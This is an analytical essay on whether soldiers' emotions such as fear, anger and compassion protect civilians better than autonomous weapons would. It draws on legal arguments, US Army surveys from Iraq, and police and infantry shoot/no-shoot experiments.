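The legal reply resolves some versions of the toy-gun scene. As Sassóli pointed out, if the guns are obviously toys, the soldier may not fire even if the mother is inciting hatred and the children would like to kill him. A robot would then only need to recognise that the guns are toys. If the guns look real but the mother is shouting something like "put your toys down", a robot with translation software might understand her when a foreign soldier could not.

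In the remaining version, the guns look real and the mother shouts nothing as clear as "toy" or "play". Heller conceded that a human soldier is better placed here. The robot might recognise her fear just as well, but the soldier would better understand that she probably dreads a misunderstanding and is not trying to protect two young insurgents. Heller had no doubt that the soldier would also be better at recognising the children's actions as play. In 2023 he even agreed with the critics that machines will never read minds the way people do. But that is a point about method, and a robot that reached the right answer in an inhuman way would still spare the children.

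Heller conceded that a soldier could understand the scene, but asked whether he actually would. A post on the blog Duck of Minerva had put a similar question to Human Rights Watch about how well soldiers typically understand intentions. Heller answered with the example of his sleepless, grieving recruit, who could go wrong at any of four steps: reading the mother's face, recognising the game, concluding that the children are not taking part in hostilities, and lowering his weapon instead of firing by reflex.

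Needing to get all four steps right makes this worse. Suppose a rested soldier gets each step right 95% of the time, and mistakes at different steps are independent. He will get all four right about 81% of the time. If exhaustion cuts his success at each step to 80%, that falls to about 41%. But by the same arithmetic, a robot that is flawless at three of the steps and recognises children's play only half the time will fail in half of these encounters.

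Some of Heller's other changes to the scene would hinder a robot too. Gunfire that drowns out the mother's voice would also keep a microphone from picking it up, and a fifteen-year-old with a realistic rifle is harder for anyone to judge than a small child. Only the lost sleep, the grief, the terror and, to some extent, the heat would hinder the soldier but not the robot.

Heller bases his claim that soldiers misread faces on laboratory research. Nicola Binetti and colleagues found in 2022 that people differ widely in what they think a given emotion looks like, with considerable overlap between fear and sadness. Heller reports that people often mistake fear for sadness and sadness for anger. These mistakes are real, but they fit his example badly. A soldier who mistakes the mother's fear for sadness has no new reason to shoot. The danger is to a grieving person, such as a father walking towards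 the barrier from which soldiers fired on his son, because a guard may mistake his sadness for anger.

So a soldier's emotions do not ensure that he reads civilians well, though Heller still expected a robot to do worse in the conceded version of the toy-gun scene. Guarini and Bello's weaker requirement, that a robot should be able to recognise emotion, is reasonable for work at close range among people without uniforms. There is little reason to require this elsewhere, since a gunner firing artillery never sees the people he kills and a drone's camera may not show a face clearly enough to read. Human Rights Watch's requirement that the robot should *have* emotions remains unproven unless simulation is the only method of recognising emotion that works.

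A robot might spare the children without understanding them. An army could program it to hold fire until somebody shot at it, so a toy gun would never trigger it. But that rule would also give two real gunmen the first shot at anyone standing behind the robot. The rule would suit a robot guarding an empty road or a fuel depot at night, but not one guarding a queue of people outside a clinic.

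## The argument that compassion restrains killing

Some critics of autonomous weapons think emotion matters most after a soldier has judged whether someone is a threat, when he decides whether to shoot. He still has to hold his fire if he recognises a driver as harmless, and he can choose to hold it even when shooting would be lawful. In their view, pity and the dread of killing restrain violence, and this restraint would be worth keeping even if robots could tell civilians from fighters perfectly.

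### Mercy for civilians and mercy for enemies

In *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014), Human Rights Watch accepted that a robot's freedom from fear and anger had some merit. But it argued that people are also reluctant to kill, and that this reluctance protects civilians. Its evidence came mostly from soldiers facing other soldiers. S.L.A. Marshall, an American brigadier general, reported after interviews with thousands of US troops in the Second World War that usually only 15 to 20% would fire at the enemy. Marshall did not attribute this to cowardice, because many of those who held their fire took great risks to rescue comrades or fetch ammunition. Historians have since questioned whether the interviews could have produced such figures. Human Rights Watch assumed that soldiers would be even more reluctant to kill bystanders and the wounded. That is plausible, but anger at the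 local population could make them less reluctant.

The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus is more concerned with enemy soldiers, whom the law allows an army to kill. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022), he argues that human agency consists in being able to refuse an order. A soldier with an enemy in his sights can still change his mind, but once an autonomous weapon has picked a target, nobody can revise the decision to kill. Leveringhaus had already made this replacement of human agency his main moral objection to such weapons in *What's so bad about killer robots?* (2016). He accepts that enemy combatants have no right to be spared, but thinks that pity or mercy can still be a good reason to spare them, because killing may be permissible without being desirable.

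In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) made a similar point when it called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It argued that removing people from life-and-death decisions removes the chance that someone will "decide not to use force even if it would be lawful". The ICRC (2026) still objects to the loss of human judgement in these decisions.

Michael Walzer gives an example in *Just and Unjust Wars* from Anzio, Italy, during the Second World War. Some British soldiers saw a German soldier enjoying the spring weather, unaware that they could shoot him. They argued about whether to kill him and decided to scare him away instead. Their sergeant told them they should have shot him, since he would now tell his friends exactly where the British trenches were. Walzer saw the soldiers' choice as compassionate. A robot programmed to attack any enemy soldier in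 the open would have killed the man.

### Obedience without feeling

In 2010 the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh compared robots that follow rules but have no emotions to psychopaths. He argued that if morality depends on emotion, such robots would be dangerous however well they followed their rules, because they would not be full moral agents. But he thought the problem might be solved if future robots learned to behave as if they had emotions, since people already rely on the appearance of emotion when they deal with each other.

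The comparison with psychopaths is only partly apt. A psychopath who robs someone wants the money and lacks the pity that might stop him. A robot lacks the pity but has no wish for money either. Its orders take the place of the psychopath's motives, so the danger depends heavily on who gives them. (How well psychopaths can tell right from wrong is a question for experiments.)

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser worried about those orders. Heller quotes their claim that a machine without moral judgement "cannot resist an immoral order in the way that a human soldier might". They also pointed out that armies inevitably recruit a few sociopaths by accident, but that sending large numbers of them to war as a matter of policy would be quite different. They saw this as a strong reason against autonomous weapons, but thought it could be outweighed if the weapons made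 far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

Joanna Wilson, a lecturer in law at the University of the West of Scotland, makes a broader case in a 2025 essay on the ICRC's blog. She acknowledges that emotion can lead to revenge killings and calculated cruelty, but argues that it also prompts empathy and caution, which restrain violence when a situation is hard to read. She adds that artificial intelligence is no more predictable than people, because its makers often cannot explain what it does, and she would use it only as an aid to human decisions. Her point about predictability shows at most that people and machines are equally unpredictable. To show that soldiers' emotions protect civilians on balance, she would need evidence that empathy and caution save more people than anger and fear kill.

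### Does the law require mercy?

The scholar Peter Asaro had written that the law of war explicitly requires combatants to apply compassion, and Guarini and Bello had made a similar claim. Heller's first reply was that this is clearly wrong. Soldiers may kill an enemy combatant anywhere and at any time unless he is hors de combat, so the British soldiers at Anzio made an ethical choice that the law did not require.

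Human Rights Watch made a different legal argument, based on the *Martens Clause* of the First Additional Protocol. The clause says that where no treaty covers a case, civilians and combatants remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch argued that it applies because no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and cited the ICRC's description of humanity as requiring compassion. The clause also influenced the negotiations that led to a ban on blinding lasers. The lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher consider it only a failsafe for gaps in the law, which they think are rare. Even on the broader reading, the clause might be a reason to prohibit a type of weapon, but it would not oblige a soldier to spare a lawful target. Human Rights Watch itself wrote that international law does not require the inhibitions the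 organization wants to preserve.

Heller is right that soldiers have no general duty of mercy. But he also wrote that the legal argument can only be about killing combatants, because intentionally killing civilians is always unlawful. This leaves out civilians whom an army may lawfully kill. For example, the law may allow a commander to destroy a mortar even though a farmhand is working beside it, but the commander might, out of pity, wait an hour until the man has gone home. A guard who sees a shopkeeper burying a bomb for fighters, and knows they are holding his son, might shout at him instead of shooting him. Mercy beyond what the law requires can therefore save civilians as well as enemy soldiers.

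### Killing from far away

Heller next argued that compassion has little to do with most modern killing. It makes no difference to a crew dropping bombs from 25,000 feet or a soldier firing a rocket at a target 50 miles away. It matters little more to a drone operator, whose targets look like smudges on a screen.

Leveringhaus had considered this objection. He agreed that NATO pilots who bombed Serbian forces from 15,000 feet during the Kosovo war, without seeing their targets, probably gave little thought to the value of human life. But a pilot still has to decide whether to press the button, whereas nobody makes that decision once an autonomous weapon is on its way. He concluded that existing weapons are more troubling than people assume when an operator has almost no chance of stopping an attack, but he did not take this as a defence of autonomous weapons.

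An operator may be present but have little opportunity for mercy. Schwarz and Renic, in their response to Heller in the same journal, describe an American targeting system whose users can approve as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. At that rate, the work consists of repeatedly clicking "Accept". A person in this job can still refuse a target, but probably feels little of the compassion that would lead them to do so.

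Distance matters much less at a checkpoint, where the guard may be able to see the driver's face. Heller accepts that infantry still fight in most wars and that their compassion may sometimes save a civilian. A robot at a checkpoint would replace the soldiers who have the best chance to feel pity. The people who programmed and launched it might be compassionate, but as the ICRC points out, they would not choose its specific targets or know who those targets were. They could not take pity on a particular driver, though they could tell the robot never to fire at anyone who looked younger than sixteen.

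### Mistakes and massacres

Compassion cannot prevent accidental or mistaken killings, which Heller considers by far the most common cause of civilian deaths in combat. By one estimate he cites, misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. A guard who mistakes a driver for a bomber may shoot out of compassion for the people queuing behind him.

This is mostly right, but compassion can also affect how sure a guard wants to be before he fires. Suppose 100 cars approach, each with a 60% chance of carrying a bomb, and the guard judges those odds correctly. If he shoots whenever a bomb is more likely than not, he will shoot at every car and kill about 40 innocent drivers. If dread of killing an innocent person makes him wait until he is 80% sure, he will not shoot at all, which spares those drivers but lets about 60 bombs through. A robot could be just as cautious without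 feeling anything, because an engineer could set its threshold at 80%, or at whatever level the army thought right.

Heller also objected that anyone who counts the civilians saved by compassion must also count those whom soldiers kill deliberately despite being capable of compassion. He cited the Early Warning Project, which tracks mass killing and listed 20 places where more than 1,000 civilians a year were dying this way. He thought such killings almost certainly far outnumber the cases in which compassion saves someone.

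The list is good evidence that compassion often fails, but weaker evidence about how much it achieves. Soldiers who quietly let a family go usually leave no record of it, so these cases are harder to count than massacres. Robots would not necessarily have prevented the killings on the list either, since obedient machines would also be useful to people planning a massacre.

People who plan to harm civilians can use technology that is not autonomous. Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argued that people had meticulously planned some of the most shocking harms to civilians involving AI in current wars, and that the AI did exactly what they asked. If so, human involvement did not restrain these operations.

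### Refusing an order

The argument about unlawful orders requires only that some soldiers refuse them, not that soldiers are kind in general. Heller replied that people who can disobey an illegal order can also obey it, and that the number of civilians murdered in wars suggests soldiers obey far more often.

That may be true, but the number of murders does not establish it. To know how often soldiers refuse, one would also need to know how many orders they defied and how many a commander never gave because he expected defiance. Human Rights Watch stressed this last effect, arguing that an abusive leader has some reason to fear even hardened troops, who can turn on him if he orders them to fire on their own people. He would not have that fear with autonomous weapons.

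Rare refusals can matter because a massacre usually takes many people. If each soldier in a platoon of 30 has a 5% chance of refusing to shoot villagers, and they decide independently, there is about a 79% chance that at least one will refuse. Thirty robots running the same software would all refuse or all obey. Real soldiers influence each other, so the true chance of a refusal could be much lower, and one refusal may not save anybody. But someone who refuses may warn the victims, report the crime or step in, as the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson did at My Lai.

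Schwarz and Renic did not answer Heller's points about compassion one by one, but they denied that critics of autonomous weapons need to think people are mostly good in war. They wrote that history contains endless examples of human cruelty, but also shows the danger of systematic and anonymous methods of killing that take away individual agency. They also argued that knowing a target's characteristics is different from understanding what it means to kill a person. Even a soldier carrying out a routine order has some of that understanding. Heller could reply that many soldiers have understood this and killed anyway. But a commander planning a crime has to reckon with that understanding in soldiers, and would not have to if using a machine.

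### The cost of sparing an enemy

In his last reply, Heller sides with the sergeant at Anzio. He argues that the German soldier had been trained to kill and, if he lived, would probably go back to doing it. For all the British soldiers knew, he might later execute prisoners or murder Jews. Heller adds that mercy is harmless to an army only while it is rare. If enough soldiers refused to shoot, their side would lose, which would be a disaster if it were defending itself against an aggressor. He notes that few do refuse, and cites figures from Vietnam showing that about 90% of soldiers fired at the enemy.

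The sergeant had a specific reason to regret the decision, because the man could give away the position of the trenches. Heller's more general point is less convincing, because sparing an enemy does not always lead to more deaths than shooting him. The British soldiers could not know whether the German would kill again or surrender the next morning. In a war between armies of similar size in which most soldiers survive, the average soldier kills fewer than one enemy. On that crude count, letting an ordinary soldier go leads to less than one death on average, while shooting him certainly causes one. But a sergeant responsible for his own men will not weigh their lives and the enemy's equally, and a soldier directing artillery is far more dangerous than average.

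Leveringhaus thinks mercy could sometimes be wrong, as when it spares members of a genocidal militia on their way to a massacre. He also allows that autonomous weapons might save so many lives that it would be right to accept the loss of human agency, but he puts the burden of proof on those who say they would. *Bez prawa do litości* ("Without the Right to Mercy", 2020), a Polish article, argues that the absence of mercy is the only objection based on human dignity that is both valid and distinct from other arguments, but that it is too weak to justify a global ban.

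### A refusal written in code

A robot might not need compassion to refuse an unlawful order. Heller points to roboticists who believe engineers could build in basic rules of war that no operator or commander could override. Arkin proposed storing the permanent rules in a part of the robot's memory that nobody could change without two people's permission. A robot with such rules would not attack anyone it had identified as a civilian, whatever its orders. Unlike a soldier, it would not give in to threats or pressure from the rest of the platoon.

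This would be a real safeguard against a rogue lieutenant who ordered a robot to shoot villagers. It would be a weaker one against a government that wanted the villagers dead, because the government could appoint both key holders. Heller thinks criminal orders or programming would almost always leave a trace in the machine, but a trace helps to convict someone only after the killing, and only if investigators can get hold of the robot.

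A commander might not even need to change the rule. The robot refuses only if it classifies the villagers as civilians, so he could add their faces to a list of known fighters, or tell it that everyone still in the village after noon is hostile. A soldier given the same list might notice that it included a woman of eighty and a boy with a schoolbag. He might obey anyway, but he would have a reason to doubt the list from what he saw himself. Engineers could give a robot some of the same protection against a false list by making it check every list against what its cameras show. That check would be only as good as the robot's ability to recognise civilians, which Heller admits will sometimes be poor.

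Some philosophers think that no set of rules, or at least none short enough to be practical, could capture moral judgement. *A case for "killer robots"* cites a reply by the philosopher Susanne Burri, who argued that robots need not be sophisticated moral thinkers for nearly all the harm they inflict to be permissible. People could do the moral reasoning beforehand and confine the robots to situations where simple rules are enough. This works well for a robot hunting submarines far from any shipping lane, but much less well at a checkpoint outside a town, where the people who set the limits cannot foresee everyone who will drive up.

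A ban on attacking civilians would also not protect the farmhand beside the mortar, the shopkeeper with the bomb or the German at Anzio, because the law permits the attacks that would kill them. An army could write stricter rules, such as ordering its robots to delay any strike that can safely wait until bystanders leave, or to warn a man digging in the road before firing at him. These rules would sometimes spare people whom a frightened or vengeful soldier would have killed. But if enemies learned that robots never shoot unarmed men lying in the sun, they could send unarmed men to lie there and watch the trenches, and the army would then have to decide whether to keep the rule.

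## What soldiers and fighters say in surveys and interviews

Arkin's main evidence that anger endangers civilians comes from soldiers' answers to a US Army questionnaire. The Red Cross has asked fighters in other wars why they obey or break the laws of war, and Marshall based his claim that most riflemen would not shoot on interviews. Soldiers know things about their motives that no outsider can observe, but they may hide what they did or misjudge why they did it.

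### The US Army's 2006 survey in Iraq

Between August and October 2006, the U.S. Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team of the Iraq war surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq and held group discussions with some of the troops. It was the first of these teams to ask about ethics. Its report, the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006), became public in May 2007.

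Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect, according to JURIST's *Pentagon troop survey finds abusing Iraqi non-combatants broadly accepted* (2007). More than a third would have allowed torture to save a comrade's life. Arkin also noted that 17% agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents, a belief that abandons the distinction between civilians and combatants.

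About 10% of the troops said they had damaged Iraqi property, or hit or kicked a noncombatant, when it was not necessary. The Army's summary, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007), reports that soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to do this as soldiers with low levels. The increase was similar for soldiers who had seen a lot of combat and for those who screened positive for a mental health problem. According to Arkin, the advisory team also linked ethical violations to losing a member of one's own team.

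The Sun Journal reports that 62% of soldiers and 66% of Marines knew someone who had been killed or seriously injured, or had a casualty in their team. Only about 10% admitted mistreating anyone, so at least five in six of the troops who had experienced such a loss reported no mistreatment.

The exact percentages are uncertain because published accounts of the survey differ. The share of soldiers who would report a comrade for killing or injuring an innocent noncombatant is 55% in Type Investigations (2007) but 44% in Warner and colleagues. Warner's team also reports that 13% had damaged property, which is higher than the Army's figure of 10% for damage and blows combined. The two analyses may have handled unanswered questions differently. A larger limitation is that the 10% figure does not cover killings, and a soldier who kicks a man in anger is not necessarily more likely to misjudge a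 driver.

### What the link with anger can show

The soldiers reported their anger and their conduct in the same questionnaire, so the survey can't show which came first. Some newspapers still treated it as proof of a cause. The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers* quotes The New York Times as writing that repeated and extended tours "escalate anger" and make troops more likely to lash out at civilians.

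Combat could have produced both the anger and the mistreatment. A soldier who searches houses under fire every day has more reasons to be angry than a clerk on the base, and more chances to mistreat civilians. Or the mistreatment could have come first, if a soldier who had beaten a man told himself afterwards that the man deserved it and grew angrier at Iraqis. Honesty might also explain part of the link, because soldiers who are willing to admit that they are furious may also be more willing to admit that they hit someone.

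Interviews can show the order of events, which questionnaires leave out. In Type Investigations, a veteran described how, after a roadside bomb went off, soldiers "just started shooting anywhere" and hit a baby. The shock came before the shooting, but one man's memory is not enough to establish whether his comrades fired out of fear, out of rage, or because their unit always fired after a bomb.

Even if anger caused the whole difference between angry and calm soldiers, removing it would leave most of the mistreatment. Suppose half of the troops are angry and are twice as likely as the rest to mistreat civilians. Of every 100 soldiers who mistreat civilians, about 67 will be angry and 33 calm. If all the angry soldiers became calm, the total would fall from 100 to about 67. The reduction would be larger if mild anger also does harm, because the Army compared high anger with low anger, not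 with none.

Warner and colleagues came closer to separating the possible causes when they surveyed 421 soldiers from one infantry brigade in 2008. Twenty-eight admitted causing damage or hitting someone unnecessarily. Soldiers who screened positive for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) had about four times the odds of being among the 28, but that link disappeared after adjusting for combat experience, depression, time spent outside the base, age, rank and a few other differences. Each additional point on a 45-point scale of combat experience still raised the odds by about 7%, so ten points roughly doubled them.

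This is good reason to doubt that PTSD explains much of the mistreatment, but it does not rule out anger, because the questionnaire had no separate scale for it. If combat makes soldiers angry and their anger makes them lash out, combat would predict mistreatment just as it did here. Warner's team mentions veterans who described uncontrollable rage after losing a close comrade. The analysis also had only 28 cases, which is very few for so many variables.

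### Did behaviour improve without removing emotion?

The Army's next survey, in 2007, covered 2,195 soldiers and found conduct almost unchanged. The American general in charge of central Iraq then ordered the kind of ethics training that Sharkey's argument would support. Senior leaders taught their immediate subordinates, who taught theirs, until the training reached everyone. Sessions lasted 60 to 90 minutes and used film clips, including a scene from *Platoon* in which enraged troops attack villagers and one from *Black Hawk Down* in which a soldier has to decide whether a child is a fighter.

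To measure the training's effect, Warner and colleagues compared two random samples from the same brigade. The earlier sample was the 397 soldiers who had answered the 2007 survey. The later sample was 421 of the 500 soldiers invited three to four months after the training.

| Share of soldiers who said they... | All soldiers surveyed, 2006 | All soldiers surveyed, 2007 | Brigade before training | Brigade after training |
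|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had insulted or cursed noncombatants | 37% | 34% | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Had damaged property unnecessarily | 13% | 14% | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Had hit or kicked a noncombatant unnecessarily | 6% | 6% | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant | 36% | 34% | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| Would report a comrade for killing or injuring an innocent noncombatant | 44% | 41% | 41.6% | 64.4% |

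Most of the changes in the brigade were too large to be due to chance. The exception in the table is hitting and kicking, the most serious conduct soldiers reported of themselves. The number who reported it fell only from 24 to 14. The share who had seen a comrade mistreat a noncombatant fell from 8.6% to 2.9%.

The study was not randomised and had no untrained brigade for comparison. The researchers argued that time alone should have increased misconduct, because soldiers who had been in Iraq longer generally reported more of it. The later sample had also seen more combat. But the questions about combat covered the whole deployment, while those about conduct covered only the latest three months. Violence in Iraq was much lower in early 2008 than in the summer of 2007, so the soldiers may have had fewer confrontations with civilians.

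Soldiers were no less distressed after the training. Before it, 18% screened positive for PTSD or depression, and afterwards 22% did, a difference that could be due to chance. If their conduct really improved, it did so without their first becoming emotionally healthier. The training may still have worked partly through emotion, since the sessions also covered coping with stress, and soldiers may have learned to control their anger, which nobody measured.

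There is also evidence for training that does not depend on soldiers' confessions. *The Roots of Restraint in War*, a 2018 study for the Red Cross by Terry and McQuinn, cites work by Andrew Bell on American units in Iraq and Afghanistan. Units whose officers had received more intensive training in restraint used less violence against civilians, even after Bell controlled for the officers' ability as combat leaders. Those officers might have been more careful to begin with, but the result makes it harder to dismiss the brigade's improvement as a change only in what soldiers reported.

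### Obedience, comrades and excuses

*The roots of behaviour in war* (Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard, 2004), an earlier Red Cross study, gives emotion a smaller role. It drew on a survey of some 15,000 civilians and combatants in 15 war zones, questionnaires from about 100 current or former fighters in each of Bosnia-Herzegovina, Colombia, the Republic of the Congo and Georgia, and a review of earlier research. It concluded that violations are not generally the work of sick, sadistic or irrational people, and that fighters usually act more from group pressure than from hatred "or even fear".

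Obedience, like conformity, seems to help explain why soldiers break the law. Soldiers who accept a commander's authority also tend to accept his description of the situation, so if he says a village is hostile, they see it as hostile. But explicit orders to commit crimes seem to be less common than commanders giving no specific order to respect the law, or letting their men understand that nobody will mind if they break it.

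*Moral disengagement* is the process of switching off the guilt that would normally stop a person from doing harm, and it helps fighters live with what they do. Even when calm, a fighter may tell himself that his side is the real victim, that the enemy broke the rules first, or that the people he is killing are vermin. Most of the fighters in the study accepted that they must not attack civilians, but their agreement weakened when the researchers asked about civilians helping the enemy.

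Emotion still plays a part in the 2004 account. Fighters were more inclined to commit violations in the short term if they, their families or their property had suffered violence, and Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard describe a cycle of vengeance. They do not count how many violations were committed in vengeance and how many calmly. Their conclusions emphasize group influence, obedience and moral disengagement, which is not surprising because they chose to concentrate on these factors.

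They observe that people who have gone along with a group deny it and say they were obeying orders. This is a reason for caution about all such surveys, because if soldiers are that unreliable about conformity, they may be no better at judging whether anger made them do something.

An experiment avoids this difficulty by varying the circumstances instead of asking about motives. For the 2018 study, Bell asked 409 Australian and 1,030 Philippine soldiers to advise a commander on whether to attack a bomb-maker in a residential area when the attack would probably kill civilians. Some heard that a legal officer considered the attack unlawful, some heard that most of their unit considered it unethical, some heard both, and some heard neither. Among Australian officers, hearing both reduced support for the attack the most. Lower ranks responded less to either piece of information.

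In another version, Bell varied how many of a soldier's comrades opposed a raid. Their opposition had a considerable effect, but the effect grew little once half of them were opposed. Respondents were judging an imaginary attack, and none had to do so while frightened or grieving. Still, the results show that comrades' views can push soldiers towards restraint as well as cruelty.

Terry and McQuinn disagree with the 2004 study about how to encourage that restraint. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard wanted the Red Cross to teach legal rules, backed by orders and punishment, rather than moral values, which they thought soldiers could too easily argue their way around. Terry and McQuinn found that values could motivate soldiers as strongly as the threat of punishment. One Australian said that after a fight "you need to be able to look at yourself in a mirror". Shame and pride are emotions, so on this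 evidence emotion helps restrain soldiers, even if that emotion is not pity for the victim.

Stress can lead soldiers to act against those values. At Australia's Royal Military College, cadets were short of food and sleep during a week-long exercise while instructors tried to draw them into simulated unlawful acts. Many went along, and were shocked when they later heard recordings of themselves. Terry and McQuinn add that leaders most need to repeat the rules just after a member of the unit has been killed or injured, when the desire for revenge is likely to be strongest.

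If people commit many violations while calm, a robot's lack of anger would prevent fewer of them than Arkin hoped. Its lack of comrades might help more, because it would have nobody to impress. An officer can let soldiers know with a shrug that nobody will ask about prisoners, but would have to give a robot an explicit instruction. However, a robot would also lack the conscience that makes some soldiers refuse a criminal order. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard also think that killing from a distance is easier to excuse, since the killer does not have to see the results.

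Red Cross staff in the 2004 study believed that violations more often come from an intention to attack civilians than from difficulty recognising them. Heller's view that mistakes cause most civilian deaths is compatible with this, because an honest mistake is often not a violation. Better recognition would prevent the mistakes but not the deliberate attacks.

### Marshall and the reluctance to kill

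Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard write that many studies have found people reluctant to kill at close range without special conditioning. The most famous evidence for this is the 15 to 20% figure that Human Rights Watch took from Marshall. He said he had interviewed about 400 infantry companies soon after they fought, discussing the battle with each company as a group.

The historian Roger Spiller examined this claim in 1988 and doubted that Marshall had ever done the counting. Marshall's surviving notebooks contain no sign of the statistics he would have needed. John Westover, an officer who usually accompanied him, could not remember him asking who had fired. Spiller also calculated that so many interviews would have kept Marshall busy until late 1946, more than a year after the war ended. Another historian, Robert Engen, studied questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers had filled in during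 the same war, and found little sign that their men would not shoot.

Marshall later reported that about 55% of American infantrymen fired in Korea, and Heller cites a figure of about 90% for Vietnam. Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer and psychologist, attributed the rise to training. Recruits had once shot at round bullseyes, but later fired at man-shaped targets that popped up and fell when hit, until shooting became a reflex. His explanation is plausible, but if Marshall's first figure was a guess, there may have been no rise. The Vietnam figures are also based on what soldiers said about themselves and each other.

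Firing rates are a poor measure of reluctance. A rifleman may hold his fire because he cannot see anyone, because a shot would give away his position, or because he is pinned down by machine-gun fire. Another may fire constantly but aim over everyone's heads. If Grossman is right, an army can train away most of a soldier's reluctance to shoot an armed enemy, though perhaps not his reluctance to shoot a driver who looks like his mother.

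## Experiments on shooting under fear, anger and exhaustion

Surveys show that angry soldiers report more mistreatment of civilians, but they don't show whether anger made the soldiers misjudge anyone. Experimenters can test this more directly by frightening, angering or tiring people and then counting how often they shoot someone harmless. Most use a shoot or no-shoot task, in which armed and unarmed people appear suddenly and the participant must shoot only the armed ones. Heller relies on several of these experiments, but some of his summaries make the results look stronger or simpler than they were.

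### Two ways to shoot the wrong person

A guard may start shooting more harmless people for two different reasons. He may need less evidence before he fires, which psychologists call a change in *response bias*. Or he may become worse at telling armed people from unarmed ones, which is a loss of *sensitivity*. To find out which has happened, an experimenter also has to count the armed people he shoots. Suppose 100 armed and 100 unarmed people approach a guard in each of these states:

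| State of the guard | Armed people shot | Unarmed people shot | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 90 | 10 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Frightened and quicker to shoot | 95 | 19 | 2.5 | −0.4 |
| Frightened and worse at telling people apart | 81 | 19 | 1.8 | 0 |

Fear costs nine more unarmed people in either case, but the guard who is quicker to shoot also hits more of the armed ones, while the guard who cannot tell people apart hits fewer. (The small difference between 2.6 and 2.5 comes from rounding to whole people.)

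Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, give the formulas for sensitivity, d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms), and bias, c = −0.5 × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]. Hits are the share of armed people shot, and false alarms are the share of unarmed people shot. The function z turns each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means guessing, and a d′ of 3 is close to perfect. A negative c means a bias towards shooting.

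If the guard has become too quick to shoot, a stricter rule about when to fire could in principle return him to his calm performance. But if he has become worse at telling who is armed, a rule strict enough to bring the number of unarmed people he shoots back down from 19 to 10 would leave him shooting only 68 of the 100 armed ones. In that case, a clearer view, more time or some sleep would help him more.

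### Fear of being shot

The best-known experiment on fear is *Shoot or don't shoot?* (2012), by Arne Nieuwenhuys, Geert Savelsbergh and Raôul Oudejans. They tested 36 Dutch police officers with an average of 15 years' service. Life-size suspects on a video screen either drew a gun and fired or showed empty hands and surrendered. According to *The Anxiety Bias*, a post by tacticalscience, each officer faced 48 suspects with a "shoot-back cannon" switched off and 48 with it switched on. When on, the cannon fired plastic projectiles at the officer's legs as armed suspects shot, and each officer took five to seven hits.

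*Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of eye-tracking research by Li and Cui (2026), reports that officers shot 11.81% of the surrendering suspects with the cannon off and 18.29% with it on. Heller quotes the original paper as saying that errors "almost doubled" and that officers shot one surrendering suspect in five. Both phrases overstate the review's figures, since errors rose by about 55% and officers shot slightly fewer than one suspect in five.

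The fear seems to have changed the officers' response bias. They still shot armed suspects, and slightly faster. They looked at much the same places whether or not the cannon was on. They also fired at surrendering suspects roughly 80 to 100 milliseconds sooner than at armed ones, probably before they could see whether there was a gun. Many said afterwards that when the cannon was on, they often shot at the first sight of a suspect. This resembles the scenario fulfilment that Arkin described, and fear made it worse.

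Even the calm officers shot more than one in nine surrendering suspects. Removing the fear would have prevented only about a third of the frightened officers' wrongful shots, so a robot that was only as good as a calm officer would still fire the other two-thirds.

In a follow-up by the same group, which Li and Cui also review, officers shot 9.74% of surrendering suspects under low threat and 16.51% under high threat, and three weeks of practice did not shrink the gap. Practice can improve aim under fear, however. In *Training with anxiety* (Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans, 2011), 27 officers shot at an opponent who sometimes fired back with soap cartridges. Fear made all of them less accurate at first, but the group that then practised under fire no longer lost accuracy. These results suggest that the better training Sharkey proposes would help frightened soldiers avoid hitting people behind a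 target, but would not make them less likely to shoot a harmless person they had mistaken for a threat.

Another experiment from the Netherlands is closer to the checkpoint case, because the suspect was approaching. In *Effects of threat on police officers' shooting behavior* (2012), officers under greater threat fired earlier, while the suspect was further away. They apparently judged the distance as accurately as before, but the same distance now seemed more dangerous. A frightened guard might likewise know that the car was 60 metres away and still fire when he would normally have waited.

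Nibbeling (2014) ran a similar test with 22 Dutch infantrymen in a practice house in a military training village. At two points an opponent stepped out from behind a cupboard five metres away, six times in quick succession, and either raised his hands or aimed a gun. In the frightening version he sometimes fired soap cartridges, which hurt and leave bruises, and the soldiers knew that their colleagues would see their scores. They shot somewhat more surrendering opponents in this version, but the increase narrowly missed statistical significance and probably amounts to a handful of shots. Their ability to tell surrendering opponents from those aiming a gun did not measurably change. They were also slightly more inclined to shoot overall, but this difference narrowly missed significance too.

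The effect on aim was much larger. In a separate task, with targets on an opponent's chest and legs, the soldiers hit about 67% of the time in the calm version and about 35% in the frightening one. Their hit rate therefore fell by about half, though Heller describes the fall as 20 to 40%. Heller also calls the soldiers "experienced infantry", but their average age was 21 and none had been on an actual mission. Part of the fall may have come from having to aim at a person, because the calm version used a dummy and the frightening one used a living man.

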